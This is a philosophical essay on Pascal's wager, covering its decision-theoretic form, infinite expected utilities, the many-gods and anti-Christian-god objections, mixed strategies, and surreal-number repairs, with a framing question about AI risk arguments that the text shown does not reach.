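# Two objections to Pascal's wager, and whether they apply to AI risk

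## Pascal's argument and the decision theory behind it

Pascal's wager is an argument for believing in God, which the French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) left among his papers when he died. It says that people who don't know whether God exists should take up a religious life, because the possible reward is infinite and what they would give up is finite. Philosophers still argue about it, partly because of what it would mean for religion and partly because it is the extreme case of a common pattern of reasoning, in which a small probability matters a great deal because the stakes are enormous. In a dispute over genetic research that the philosopher Stephen Stich discussed in 1978, one side wanted a total ban if there was "even the smallest possibility" of a laboratory creating a bacterium against which humans were helpless. *Pascal's Wager*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,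 lists this argument among the wager's descendants. Critics sometimes dismiss the argument that AI could cause human extinction as another of them. Whether that is fair depends on what is wrong with Pascal's argument.

In the spring of 1658 Pascal presented a plan for a large defence of Christianity to friends. He worked on it when his health allowed until his death in August 1662, and the first edition of the surviving notes, the *Pensées* ("Thoughts"), came out in 1670, according to *Blaise Pascal (1623–1662)*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The wager takes up one note, headed "Infinite, nothing", written on both sides of two pieces of paper, with handwriting running in all directions and many erasures. Nobody knows exactly when Pascal wrote it. Ian Hacking's chapter on the note, *The great decision* (2013), has 1658 in its heading with a question mark.

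Anselm, Aquinas and Descartes had all tried to prove that God exists, but Pascal thought the question could not be settled by proof. In *Pensées*, he writes that "Reason can decide nothing here" and likens the matter to a coin landing heads or tails at an infinite distance from us. He instead offers what philosophers call a prudential reason to believe, which concerns what is good for the believer, whereas an evidential reason concerns what is true. (A patient who would recover faster if she felt sure of recovering has a prudential reason to feel sure, whatever her scans show.) His note gives a rule of action for people who have given up on proof. Thirouin (1994), in *Propositions sur le « Pari » de Pascal*, stresses that it contains neither a mathematical proof that God exists nor an estimate of the probability that he does.

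Pascal also doesn't let his reader abstain: "You must wager. It is not optional." Someone who puts off the question lives as an unbeliever in the meantime and may die as one.

### Utility, credence and expected utility

The modern version of the wager uses three terms from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. *Utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing. *Credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

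The philosophers Hájek and Jackson illustrate this with a coin toss in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. You receive $10 if the coin lands heads and pay $1 if it lands tails. Suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility to you and your credence in heads is 0.5.

Take the bet: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5

Decline the bet: (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 0) = 0

In expected utility theory, the rational act is the one with the highest expected utility, so you should take the bet. The $4.50 is roughly the average the bet would pay per toss if you took it many times, though no single toss pays that amount.

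If you suspect the coin is biased against heads, the bet is still worth taking as long as your credence in heads is above 1/11, or about 9%. At that credence the bet breaks even, because a 1/11 chance of winning ten dollars offsets a 10/11 chance of losing one. If the prize rises to $1,000, the break-even credence falls to 1 in 1,001, and for a prize of a million dollars it is about one in a million. Any finite prize has some positive credence below which the bet is not worth taking, but the main version of the wager offers an infinite prize, for which no such credence exists.

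Pascal had worked out much of this himself. In 1654 he exchanged letters with the mathematician Pierre de Fermat about a gambler's problem: if the players have to stop a game of chance before it ends, how should they divide the money on the table? The fair division, which Pascal called the *parti*, makes it equally reasonable for a player to take his share and leave or to play on. The wager note contains a general rule of the same kind. Your stake should be to your possible gain as the chance of winning is to the chance of losing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* put this into algebra. Let *f* be the fair price of a gamble that pays *W* with probability *p* and otherwise pays nothing. You stake *f*, and if you win your gain is *W* − *f*, so the rule is

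*f* / (*W* − *f*) = *p* / (1 − *p*)

which simplifies to *f* = *pW*. That is the gamble's expected utility.

### The main version of the wager

Pascal's note gives two simpler arguments first. In one, the believer gains everything if God exists and loses nothing if God does not, so belief is the better choice whatever the probabilities. Decision theorists call this an argument from dominance. Pascal's imaginary opponent replies that he "may perhaps wager too much". This is a reasonable objection, because a religious life requires sacrifices. In the second argument, Pascal grants the objection and supposes that the odds are even. A gambler who must play would be foolish not to stake one life at even odds to win three, so he should certainly stake it for an eternity of happiness. But Hacking called the assumption of even odds "a monstrous premiss", and many people don't accept it.

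The argument that philosophers usually mean by "Pascal's wager" doesn't require even odds that God exists. In the table of outcomes below, *p* is your credence that God exists, and *a*, *b* and *c* are any finite numbers.

| | God exists (credence *p*) | God does not exist (credence 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *a* |
| Wager against God | *b* | *c* |

The infinite utility is salvation. The number *a* is the value of a religious life in a world without God, and *c* is the value of an irreligious one. Some commentators replace *b* with minus infinity to represent hell. Hájek and Jackson find that hard to reconcile with Pascal's remark that God's justice to the damned is "less vast" than His mercy to the saved. The choice makes no difference to the argument as it stands, since either value is lower than ∞.

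The argument has three premises:

1. The table is correct. Either God exists or God does not, you can wager for or against, and the outcomes have the utilities shown.
2. Rationality requires you to give God's existence a positive probability, however small.
3. Rationality requires you to choose the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

Ordinary arithmetic has no number ∞, so the calculation needs two extra rules:

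∞ + *r* = ∞, for any real number *r*

∞ × *r* = ∞, for any real number *r* greater than 0

The addition rule is close to Pascal's own words. "Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it," he writes at the top of the note. The expected utilities are then

Wager for God: (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *a*) = ∞

Wager against God: (*p* × *b*) + ((1 − *p*) × *c*) = a finite number

In the upper line, *p* × ∞ is ∞ by the multiplication rule, and adding the finite term makes no difference by the addition rule. The size of *p* therefore doesn't matter. A credence of one in a trillion gives the same answer as a credence of one half, so by premise 3 you should wager for God. Pascal's French for this step is *cela ôte tout parti*, which the standard English translation unhelpfully renders as "It is all divided". Thirouin explains the phrase through the gambler's problem. An infinite prize can't be divided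 fairly, because no finite sum would compensate a player for leaving the game.

Premise 3 is somewhat harder to defend here. The usual defence of maximising expected utility is that, over many bets, a person's average winnings tend towards the expected value. But a person makes the wager only once, and if her credence is one in a trillion, then by her own estimate she will almost certainly get nothing for it. The law of large numbers, the theorem normally cited for the long-run claim, also requires the expected value to be finite.

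### What infinity does to the calculation

Standard decision theory does not allow infinite utilities. One of its usual axioms, continuity, says that if you prefer A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for you as B. Suppose A is salvation, with infinite utility, B is a dollar and C is nothing. Any nonzero chance of salvation is worth more than the dollar, and a zero chance is worth less, so no gamble is worth exactly a dollar. The infinite entry in premise 1 therefore conflicts with the theory that is supposed to support premise 3.

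Hájek has argued that rational preferences need not obey continuity. He and Jackson also describe a way to avoid the problem by making the reward finite. Pascal is addressing a finite number of people, so among those who give God any chance at all, someone has the lowest credence. A finite reward large enough to persuade that person would persuade the others too. The arithmetic seems right to me, but a defender of the wager still has to explain why salvation should be worth that particular enormous amount.

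The multiplication rule causes a different problem, which Antony Duff raised in 1986 and Hájek developed in 2003. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this plan is (½ × ∞) + (½ × a finite number), which is ∞, the same as for wagering for God outright. Wagering only if your ticket wins a lottery with a million tickets also has infinite expected utility. So does going out for a hamburger, provided there is some chance that you will end up a believer anyway. Since all these acts have the same expected utility, the three premises don't show that you should wager for God rather than do one of the others, and the argument as it stands is invalid.

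The obvious repair is to choose, among acts with infinite expected utility, the one most likely to bring the infinite reward. Hardly anyone would be indifferent between a 0.9 chance of salvation and a 0.1 chance. But this repair adds to premise 3 something Pascal does not supply. The rules also leave ∞ − ∞ undefined, so an act with some chance of infinite reward and some chance of infinite loss has no expected utility.

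### What wagering means

Pascal's opponent eventually accepts the reasoning but complains that he is "so made that I cannot believe". Pascal tells him to do what other converts did: behave as if he believed, take holy water, have masses said. In time this will "naturally make you believe, and deaden your acuteness". (The French for the last part, *vous abêtira*, is blunter and means something like "will make you a beast".) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore interprets wagering for God as adopting practices that lead to belief and keeping them up until death. On this reading, anyone who does not set out on such a life is wagering against God.

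Three well-known objections have short answers. The first is that the argument fails for a person whose credence in God is exactly zero, because 0 × ∞ is normally taken to be 0, but such certainty is hard to justify. The second, that people cannot choose their beliefs, is weaker if wagering means adopting practices. *Pascal's Wager about God*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that nobody can get to school just by deciding to, because they also have to get up, get dressed and walk there. The third is that the resulting belief would be insincere. William James thought that belief adopted after such a calculation would lack the soul of real faith, and that in God's place he would enjoy denying these believers their reward. The worry that God might really do this amounts to proposing a different god from Pascal's.

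The many-gods objection challenges premise 1, the table, because other possible gods also offer infinite rewards, some of them for not believing in Pascal's God. Nothing shows that Pascal's God is more probable than a rival who rewards the opposite choice. The exploitation objection challenges premise 3, the rule of maximising expected utility, because anyone who acts on every claim of a vast payoff, however improbable, can be exploited by people who make such claims.

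## Rival gods and what they do to the calculation

Pascal's table has one column for a world with God and one for a world without. By "God" he meant the God of Catholic Christianity, so the second column covers every other possibility, including worlds with a different god. If any of those gods also gives infinite rewards, the entries in that column are wrong and the table needs more columns. The effect on the argument depends on whom the other gods reward.

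### Other religions and invented gods

The best-known early version of the objection comes from the French philosopher Denis Diderot. He paraphrased Pascal as arguing that you risk nothing by believing a religion that turns out to be false, and everything by rejecting one that turns out to be true. Diderot replied that an imam could make the same argument for Islam.

Sources disagree about when Diderot wrote this remark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 1746, while *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) cites a collected edition of 1875–77. The remark comes from an *Addition* that Diderot wrote some years after his 1746 book, the *Pensées philosophiques*, and did not publish. His follower Naigeon first printed the *Addition* in 1770, incompletely and without Diderot's name. The remark is number 59 in the *Addition*, and the 1746 book has its own number 59 on a different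 subject, which may explain the wrong date.

J. L. Mackie made the same point in 1982 with a longer list. He wrote that the one church that offers salvation might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunni Muslims, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. Here is the table with one such rival, assuming that each god saves his own followers and that nobody suffers an infinite punishment.

| | Pascal's God exists | The rival god exists | No god exists |
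|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Pascal's God | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Follow the rival god | finite | ∞ | finite |
| Follow neither | finite | finite | finite |

If both gods have positive credence, the first two rows both have infinite expected utility by Pascal's own rules. The argument therefore no longer favours Christianity over its rival. It still favours religion over unbelief, because the third row has only finite expected utility. Diderot's objection thus gives an unbeliever a reason to hesitate between Christianity and Islam, but not a reason to reject both.

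The rival gods need not belong to any religion that people practise. James Cargile pointed out in 1966 that for every real number *x* you can imagine a god who likes contemplating *x* more than any other activity. If each of these gods saves his own followers, following any one to whom you give a positive credence has infinite expected utility.

That proviso rules out most of Cargile's gods. The real numbers are uncountable, so even an infinitely long list could not include them all, and nobody can give a positive credence to uncountably many rival gods. At most one god can have a credence above 1/2, at most two above 1/3, at most three above 1/4, and so on. Every god with a positive credence appears at some step of this sequence, and each step adds only finitely many, so they would all fit on a list. The rest must have a credence of zero or an *infinitesimal* one, which is greater than zero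 but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

Rival gods are a problem for the wager even when they can be listed one by one. In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, Oppy discusses an example from Richard Gale: one god saves only those who believe in him and step on exactly one pavement crack in their lives, another requires two cracks, and so on without end. If you halve your credence with each extra crack, every god gets a positive credence and the total stays below one. Because the reward is infinite, any positive credence gives an infinite expected value, so bets on all these gods tie.

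### Gods who reverse the rewards

None of these gods gives anyone a reason to avoid religion altogether. The *anti-Christian god* would, because he rewards those who reject Christianity and punishes those who accept it. Michael Martin, in his 1983 article "Pascal's Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God", called a god of this type a "perverse master". The rewards could even be reversed without a god. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober imagined undiscovered laws of nature under which atheists experience eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. Jackson and Rogers defend a version of the wager in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, but they agree that this hypothesis, which they call "Atheism+", should have a credence above zero.

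In the next table, *p* is your credence in the Christian God and *q* your credence in the anti-Christian god.

| | Christian God exists (*p*) | Anti-Christian god exists (*q*) | Neither exists (1 − *p* − *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | ∞ | −∞ | finite |
| Don't believe | −∞ | ∞ | finite |

Lee (1999), in *Objections to Pascal's Wager*, has nearly the same table, but puts question marks after the infinite entries in the lower row. The caution is sensible, since a god who punishes Christians might not reward everybody else. The upper row is enough to stop Pascal's argument, because the expected utility of belief is now

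(*p* × ∞) + (*q* × −∞) + a finite number = ∞ − ∞

The common argument that the two gods' infinities cancel out, so that we can ignore both gods and decide on ordinary grounds, is wrong as arithmetic because ∞ − ∞ is undefined. Suppose it were 0. By Pascal's own rule ∞ + 1 = ∞, so (∞ + 1) − ∞ would also be 0. But grouping the same terms as 1 + (∞ − ∞) gives 1. Any other value for ∞ − ∞ leads to the same kind of contradiction.

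Cancelling infinities would also lead to absurd conclusions. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, describe coin tosses in which heads brings infinite happiness and tails infinite misery. One coin is fair, one lands heads nine times in ten, and one lands tails nine times in ten. Everyone would prefer the coin that favours heads. If the infinities cancelled, all three tosses would be worth zero and there would be no reason to prefer any of them.

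When expected utility is undefined, the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility gives no answer, which is different from a tie or a value of zero. This is bad for Pascal, who needed the rule to recommend belief, but it doesn't help the unbeliever either. She could decide on ordinary grounds, such as how pleasant a religious life would be, only if the infinite terms cancelled.

Infinite punishment makes the sum undefined. A god who gave unbelievers infinite bliss and Christians nothing would produce another tie, between belief and unbelief. Established religions can also produce ∞ − ∞, if each religion's god sends the other's followers to an infinite hell. Jackson and Rogers set out that case for Christianity and Islam. Following either religion has an undefined expected value, and plain atheism, which either god would punish, has an expected value of −∞.

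### The same choice with finite stakes

With finite numbers the calculation does have an answer. Let heaven be worth *V* and hell −*V*, and let *c* be the cost of living religiously (no longer the value of an irreligious life). The believer pays this cost whichever god exists, and life is otherwise worth zero. Then

Believe: *pV* − *qV* − *c*

Don't believe: *qV* − *pV*

Belief has the higher expected utility when 2(*p* − *q*)*V* is greater than *c*, which is to say when

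*p* − *q* > *c* / (2*V*)

Without the anti-Christian god, *q* would be zero and the condition would be *p* > *c* / (2*V*). Adding him replaces *p*, the probability of the Christian God, with *p* − *q*.

Belief can have the higher expected utility even when *p* is only slightly larger than *q*. Suppose heaven is worth a trillion times what a believer gives up to live a religious life, so that *V* = 10¹² and *c* = 1. Belief is then better if *p* exceeds *q* by more than 5 × 10⁻¹³. Take *q* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.01000001, a difference of 10⁻⁸, or one millionth of *q*. The expected utility of belief is 10,000 − 1 = 9,999 and that of unbelief is −10,000, so belief is better by 19,999 times what the believer gives up.

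With stakes this large, the unbeliever therefore needs the two gods to be almost exactly equally probable, not just about equally probable, or she needs the anti-Christian god to be more probable. Pascal does not need to show that his God is far more probable than the rival, although defenders of the wager sometimes try to. But a tiny difference can also count against belief. If the anti-Christian god is more probable by the same 10⁻⁸, belief loses by 20,001 units.

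The factor of two in the formula comes from counting hell as well as heaven. If both gods withheld heaven but punished nobody, the condition would be *p* − *q* > *c* / *V*, and the necessary gap would be twice as large, though still tiny. The assumption that *V* is the same for both gods matters more. Let *S* be the difference in value between heaven and hell if the Christian God exists, and let *T* be the corresponding difference for his rival. Belief in the Christian God is then the better choice when *pS* − *qT* > *c*, so it can be the worse choice even if he is more probable, because the rival's rewards and punishments may be larger.

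### Mixed strategies

The finite calculation works because a smaller chance of heaven is worth less than a larger one. If heaven has infinite value, as Pascal assumed, a smaller chance of it is worth just as much as a larger one, even if his God has no rivals. This is why tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God came out as good as wagering outright. Decision theorists call a plan that leaves the choice to chance a *mixed strategy*.

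In Pascal's calculation, going out for a hamburger has the same infinite expected utility as wagering for God, provided there is some chance that you will end up a believer anyway. Hájek argues that a rational person can never rule this out. Many philosophers hold that a rational person gives zero credence only to contradictions, a principle they call *regularity*. Since it is not a contradiction that you will one day wager for God, you must give it some chance whatever you do now, even if you take up devil worship to prevent it. Every act therefore has infinite expected utility.

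Bradley Monton replied in 2011 that the coin-tosser will end up a believer anyway. If the coin lands tails, she is back where she started, so it is rational for her to toss again. If she keeps tossing, the coin will sooner or later land heads. Robertson answered in 2012 with a series of dice. You roll a die with 4 sides, then one with 9, then one with 16, and so on through the square numbers, and you wager for God if you ever roll a 1. The chance of never doing so is

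3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …

which approaches 1/2, so the roller may well go through the whole series without wagering. Easwaran and Monton replied in turn that an idealised person could finish the series in an instant and then start again. With uncountably many occasions for rolling, they proved, she would be certain to wager in the end. No actual person could do this, and Monton's first step already has a gap in it. If every act has the same expected utility, tossing again is permissible after tails, but so is going home.

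The problem remains even if you reject Pascal's premises. If you think there is one chance in a billion that they are all true, every act still has infinite expected utility for you, because a billionth of ∞ is ∞. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests calling this "Pascal's Revenge". It gives even people with no interest in defending the wager a reason to want a better way of comparing infinite expectations.

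### Rules for comparing infinite expectations

George Schlesinger proposed the simplest repair, which is to choose whichever act is most likely to bring the infinite reward. This rules out the coin toss, and it also breaks the tie between Pascal's God and a rival who saves his own followers if their probabilities differ at all. But the rule applies to infinite expectations, and an act that also risks an infinite hell has an undefined expectation. If we extended the rule to such acts and always chose the best chance of heaven, we would have to prefer a religion with a 2% chance of heaven and a 50% chance of hell to one with a 1% chance of heaven and no risk of hell.

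Jackson and Rogers include hell by separating how good an afterlife is at each moment from how long it lasts. A person who could have an eternity of ecstasy or an eternity of mild contentment should choose the ecstasy, though both add up to infinity. They calculate each option's expected utility over a finite period, extend the period repeatedly, and see what ratio the expected utilities approach. They illustrate this with a fictional agent, Peter, and eight simplified worldviews. The last column below is the average yearly score that Peter's choice approaches in the long run.

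| Worldview | Peter's credence | Yearly reward for followers | Yearly punishment for others | Duration | Long-run score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 100 years | 0.6 |
| Universalism | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | infinite | 0.6 |
| Plato | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 years | 0.6 |
| Buddhism | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 100 trillion years | 0.6 |
| Mormonism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | infinite | 1.2 |
| Hinduism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | infinite | 1.2 |
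| Islam | 0.03 | 10 | 20 | infinite | 1.5 |
| Christianity | 0.01 | 10 | 20 | infinite | 0.9 |

Atheism ranks first for the first century, when Peter's high credence in it counts most. By year 10,000 it ranks last. In the long run only the infinite afterlives matter, and Peter should choose Islam.

The numbers are invented to show how the method works. The gain from choosing a god with an infinite afterlife is Peter's credence in that god multiplied by the difference between the god's reward and punishment. For Islam this is 0.03 × 30 = 0.9, and for Mormonism it is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6. If two gods offer the same reward and punishment, the more probable one wins, however small the gap in credence, because any finite loss averages to zero over infinite time. If the offers differ, the less probable god can win. For example, Islam would still beat Mormonism if Peter's credence in Islam fell to 0.021.

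Jackson and Rogers also have to assume a limit on how much happiness a person can feel at one moment. Without a limit, they admit, a "super-worldview" could offer more pleasure than all the others and be the best bet even for someone who had hardly any credence in it.

Paul Bartha's *relative utilities*, which Oppy considers the best treatment of infinity available to Pascal's defenders, measure every outcome against salvation. Salvation scores 1. Any outcome that you would give up for the slightest chance of salvation scores 0, including every finite good. Wagering outright then has an expected score of *p*, the probability that Pascal's God exists, and tossing a coin to decide has *p*/2, so the mixed strategy is worse. If there might also be an anti-Christian god, with probability *q*, belief scores *p* and unbelief scores *q*, and the higher score wins however small the gap. But in the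 tables that Oppy works through, hell scores 0, the same as an ordinary death, so a religion that risks hell looks no worse than one that doesn't.

Bartha adds a second step, in which your credences change. You multiply your credence in each god by the score for wagering on him, divide by the average score, and repeat. Credences are acceptable if this process leaves them unchanged and returns them to the same values after a small disturbance. Suppose you have credences of 0.51 and 0.49 in two gods who each save only their own followers. Your credence in the first god rises to 0.52 after one round and above 0.99 after seven. Now suppose you have a credence of 0.5 in a god who saves only his followers and 0.5 in one who saves everyone. Your credence in the first god rises to two-thirds in a single round, because if you wager on him you are saved whichever god exists. You have learned nothing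 about either god, so this seems a poor reason to think that the stricter one is more likely to exist.

Bartha tries to show that only a god who saves his own followers and nobody else, as Pascal's does, can stably hold all of your credence, even when new gods are added to the table. Oppy's counterexample is a "jealous cartel", a group of gods each of whom saves the followers of any member. If you start with more credence in the cartel than in the lone god, Bartha's updating rule ends with all of your credence in the cartel. Oppy also imagines a god who rewards people for virtuously refusing to make Pascalian calculations, and the rule does not apply to this god.

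### Surreal numbers

Chen and Rubio replace ∞ with a different kind of infinite number. The *surreal numbers*, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in the 1970s, include all the real numbers together with infinite and infinitesimal ones, and the usual laws of arithmetic hold for all of them. Conway builds each number from two sets of earlier numbers, a left set and a right set, and the new number lies between them. Two empty sets give 0. With 0 on the left and nothing on the right you get 1. After infinitely many steps you can put 0, 1, 2, 3 and all the other whole numbers on the left and nothing on the right, which gives ω (omega), a number larger than any of them. Unlike Pascal's infinity, ω changes when you add to it or take a fraction of it:

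ω + 1 > ω

ω / 2 < ω

ω − ω = 0

Let salvation be worth ω. If your credence in God is 0.1, wagering for God is worth 0.1ω plus a finite amount, and tossing a fair coin over it is worth 0.05ω plus a finite amount. The first is larger, so the mixed strategy loses. An infinite hell is worth −ω, and the choice between the Christian and the anti-Christian god becomes

Believe: *p*ω − *q*ω − *c*

Don't believe: *q*ω − *p*ω

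Belief is better by 2(*p* − *q*)ω − *c*. If *p* exceeds *q* by any ordinary positive number, even one in a trillion trillion, this difference is infinite and belief wins at any finite cost. If *p* and *q* are exactly equal, the ω terms really do cancel, the difference is −*c*, and unbelief wins. So there is a system in which "the infinities cancel out" is correct arithmetic, but it requires the two credences to be exactly equal. The condition for belief is the finite formula with ω in place of *V*:

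*p* − *q* > *c* / (2ω)

The right-hand side is infinitesimal. In a footnote, Chen and Rubio illustrate the exception this creates with an imaginary woman, Theresa, who has a credence of 0.6 in Odin and 0.4 in Ra. Each god offers his followers an afterlife worth ω. The expected value of following Odin is therefore 0.2ω higher, and no sum of money from the cult of Ra could make up the difference. A bribe would work if her credences differed only by a small enough infinitesimal.

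One of Hájek's own repairs has no such exception. He gives each outcome an earthly score and a heavenly score, and compares the earthly scores only when the heavenly scores are equal. His table has no hell, but we can add one with a heavenly score of −1. Belief then has an expected heavenly score of *p* − *q* and unbelief has *q* − *p*, so even an infinitesimal difference between *p* and *q* determines which is better.

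Chen and Rubio's main example has three gods. Zeus saves his followers and damns everyone else. Athena saves everyone. Apollo saves atheists and damns everyone else, including his own worshippers, so he serves as the anti-Christian god. An ordinary life without any god is worth 100.

| | Zeus exists | Athena exists | Apollo exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
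| Follow Athena | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Follow Apollo | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Be an atheist | −ω | ω | ω | 100 |

Suppose your credences, from left to right, are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Then

Follow Zeus: 0.5ω + 0.3ω − 0.1ω + 10 = 0.7ω + 10

Be an atheist: −0.5ω + 0.3ω + 0.1ω + 10 = −0.1ω + 10

Following Athena or Apollo comes to −0.3ω + 10, so you should follow Zeus. If the credences change to 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, atheism rises to 0.3ω + 50 and Zeus falls to 0.1ω + 50, so you should be an atheist. The ranking changes because Apollo is now more probable than Zeus. The high credence in no god doesn't affect the ranking, since it adds the same 50 to every row, and neither does Athena, since she treats everyone alike.

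The calculation so far assumes that every god's payoffs involve the same infinity. The surreal numbers contain infinities of many sizes, some of them larger than any finite multiple of others. Chen and Rubio return to the first set of credences but make Apollo's reward for atheists far larger than anything Zeus can offer. Atheism is now the best choice, even though Zeus is five times as probable as Apollo. Pascal's original difficulty recurs between infinities of different sizes, because the largest one determines the best choice at any ordinary positive credence. To prevent this, you would have to give Apollo an infinitesimal credence, small enough to offset his reward. Chen and Rubio show that this works, but the arithmetic doesn't establish whether so small a credence is justified.

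Hájek has a different objection to giving salvation a surreal value. Pascal thought nothing could be better than salvation, but if it is worth ω, then ω + 1 would be better and ω² would be incomparably better. Hájek argues that every version of the wager faces a dilemma. If nothing can improve salvation, a half chance of it is as good as certainty, and mixed strategies defeat the argument. If a half chance is worth less, salvation is not the best possible thing. Chen and Rubio are willing to give up Pascal's view of salvation, and doubt that it is rational to be indifferent between salvation and salvation plus an apple.

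Giving it up seems reasonable if the result is a theory that can rank the options. But the wager was attractive because it recommended the same religion to everyone who gave God any chance at all, whatever they thought of the evidence. In Chen and Rubio's version, if a person thinks the Christian and anti-Christian gods offer equal stakes, whether they should believe in the Christian god depends on which of the two is more probable, even if the difference is slight.

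## Whether anything makes one god more probable than its rival

Critics of the wager usually say that nothing makes the Christian God more probable than the anti-Christian god. They could mean that the evidence for the two is evenly balanced, or that nobody has any evidence about which is more probable. These claims have different consequences for what an unbeliever should do.

### Balanced evidence and missing evidence

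If a coin lands heads in about half of a million tosses, you have good evidence that heads and tails are about equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a magician's coin that might have two heads, two tails or any bias in between. With that coin, you have no reason to expect heads more than tails, but no reason to think the chance of heads is one half either. The same article warns against treating ignorance as even odds. A lottery ticket either wins or doesn't, but that doesn't give it a 50% chance of winning.

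If you divide the probability equally among the possibilities, the result also depends on how you list them. If you list the Christian God and the anti-Christian god, each gets one half. If you list a Catholic God, a Protestant God and an anti-Christian god, Christianity gets two-thirds.

The unbeliever would need extraordinarily precise evidence that the two gods are equally probable. If heaven is worth a trillion times what a believer gives up by living religiously, a gap of little more than 5 × 10⁻¹³ in the Christian God's favour makes belief the better choice. Measuring a coin's bias that finely would take about 4 × 10²⁴ tosses, or more than 100 million years at a billion tosses a second. Nobody has evidence that precise about gods. Symmetry doesn't show that the gods are equally probable either. The anti-Christian god is the Christian God with his rewards swapped, but "aspirin relieves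 headaches" and "aspirin causes headaches" also mirror each other, and they aren't equally probable.

Someone with no evidence either way might do better to have an *imprecise credence*, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose all you can say is that each god has a probability somewhere between 0 and 1%. With the same trillionfold stakes, belief could then be better than unbelief by 20 billion times the burden of a religious life, or worse by about as much.

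Decision theorists disagree about how to choose in such a case. One permissive rule allows any option that comes out best on at least one probability in the range, so you may believe or not. A more cautious rule picks the option whose worst case is least bad. If living religiously means losing 1 unit of value, the worst case is −10 billion − 1 for belief and −10 billion for unbelief, so the rule favors unbelief. But if you raise the Christian God's minimum probability from 0 to 0.1%, the worst case for belief improves to −9 billion − 1, and the rule favors belief. The cautious rule's recommendation therefore depends on exactly where the ranges end, and a person with no evidence has no good way to set those endpoints.

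An unbeliever can resist the wager more easily if her credences in the two gods are imprecise than if they are exactly equal. With exactly equal credences, she must believe as soon as any evidence raises the Christian God's probability by even 10⁻⁸. If her credences are instead ranges as wide as 1%, the same evidence hardly changes them, and under the permissive rule she may still decline.

Pascal's argument from dominance needs no probabilities, but it fails once the decision table includes the anti-Christian god, because belief is the worst choice if he exists.

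### Tradition and testimony

Jeff Jordan, one of the wager's most prolific defenders, thinks we may leave invented gods out of the table. He compares them to the possibility that a tossed coin lands on its edge, which we sensibly ignore. He thinks we can also ignore a god without "the backing of a living tradition", because many generations of inquirers have examined the established religions but nobody has examined the invented ones.

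Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, defends the wager but rejects this argument. Jordan calls earlier inquirers our epistemic peers, but Pasternack replies that they knew less than we do, though they may have been as intelligent. Aquinas, for example, argued that whatever moves must have a mover, a premise that Newton's principle of inertia later undermined. Many traditional beliefs, such as the belief that demons spread disease, survived for centuries before people abandoned them. Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, also rejects Jordan's test, on epistemological and anthropological grounds.

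Another weakness of the coin comparison is that we ignore the chance that a coin lands on its edge because little depends on it. If someone offered you a trillion dollars for a coin that landed on its edge, you would want to know how often that happens. Jordan's rule discards improbable hypotheses whatever the stakes, but the wager's appeal was that large stakes make improbable hypotheses matter.

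Even if the test is sound, it doesn't separate Christianity from Islam, which also has a living tradition and centuries of scholarship. It counts against the anti-Christian god, but not against every hypothesis that reverses the rewards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an atheistic kind of Buddhism in which people reach nirvana only by clearing their minds, so someone whose mind was full of thoughts about God would fail to reach it.

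James Franklin excludes invented gods for a different reason. In *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, he says that the probabilities that matter are the ones a real person holds, but that the person has a duty to base them on evidence. A committee assessing risks to a nuclear power plant deals with the risks it has some reason to believe in. It doesn't invite philosophers to present a "many catastrophes objection" and then conclude that all precautions are pointless. Franklin assigns a probability of zero to a god that someone has merely imagined.

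He also says that such a god could acquire a positive probability if someone found a half-way reasonable argument for him. He intends this to be a low bar, and argues that the God of traditional theism clears it because apparently intelligent people still debate the arguments for God in philosophical journals. The pavement-crack gods probably fail this test, but the anti-Christian god might pass, because there is an argument about which people a good god would reward.

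Franklin does not try to exclude Islam. He says that Muslims have a different range of credible options from Pascal's readers and should do the calculation with their own. This is a reasonable account of how people decide, but it means accepting Diderot's point that an imam could use the argument too. Lebens (2020), in *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends*, goes further and argues that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for considering only one religion when they face the wager. A Jewish, a Christian and a Muslim Pascal could then each wager on his own God, but none of them has shown that his God is more probable than the others'.

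Pasternack proposes excluding any god whose rewards don't depend on our choices in a stable way. If Loki, the Norse trickster, decides on a whim whom to save, then following him has no single value to enter in the decision table. But a lottery has no fixed outcome either, and we can still calculate its expected value if we know the odds, so the rule excludes only gods whose whims have unknown odds. It doesn't exclude the God of Islam or the anti-Christian god, since each treats people consistently.

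### Whether a god without worshippers is less probable

The anti-Christian god has no scriptures or congregations. If he wanted people to find him, he would probably have some worshippers by now, so their absence is evidence against him. But if he would hide to see who stays sceptical without good evidence, we should expect no worshippers whether or not he exists, so their absence is not evidence either way.

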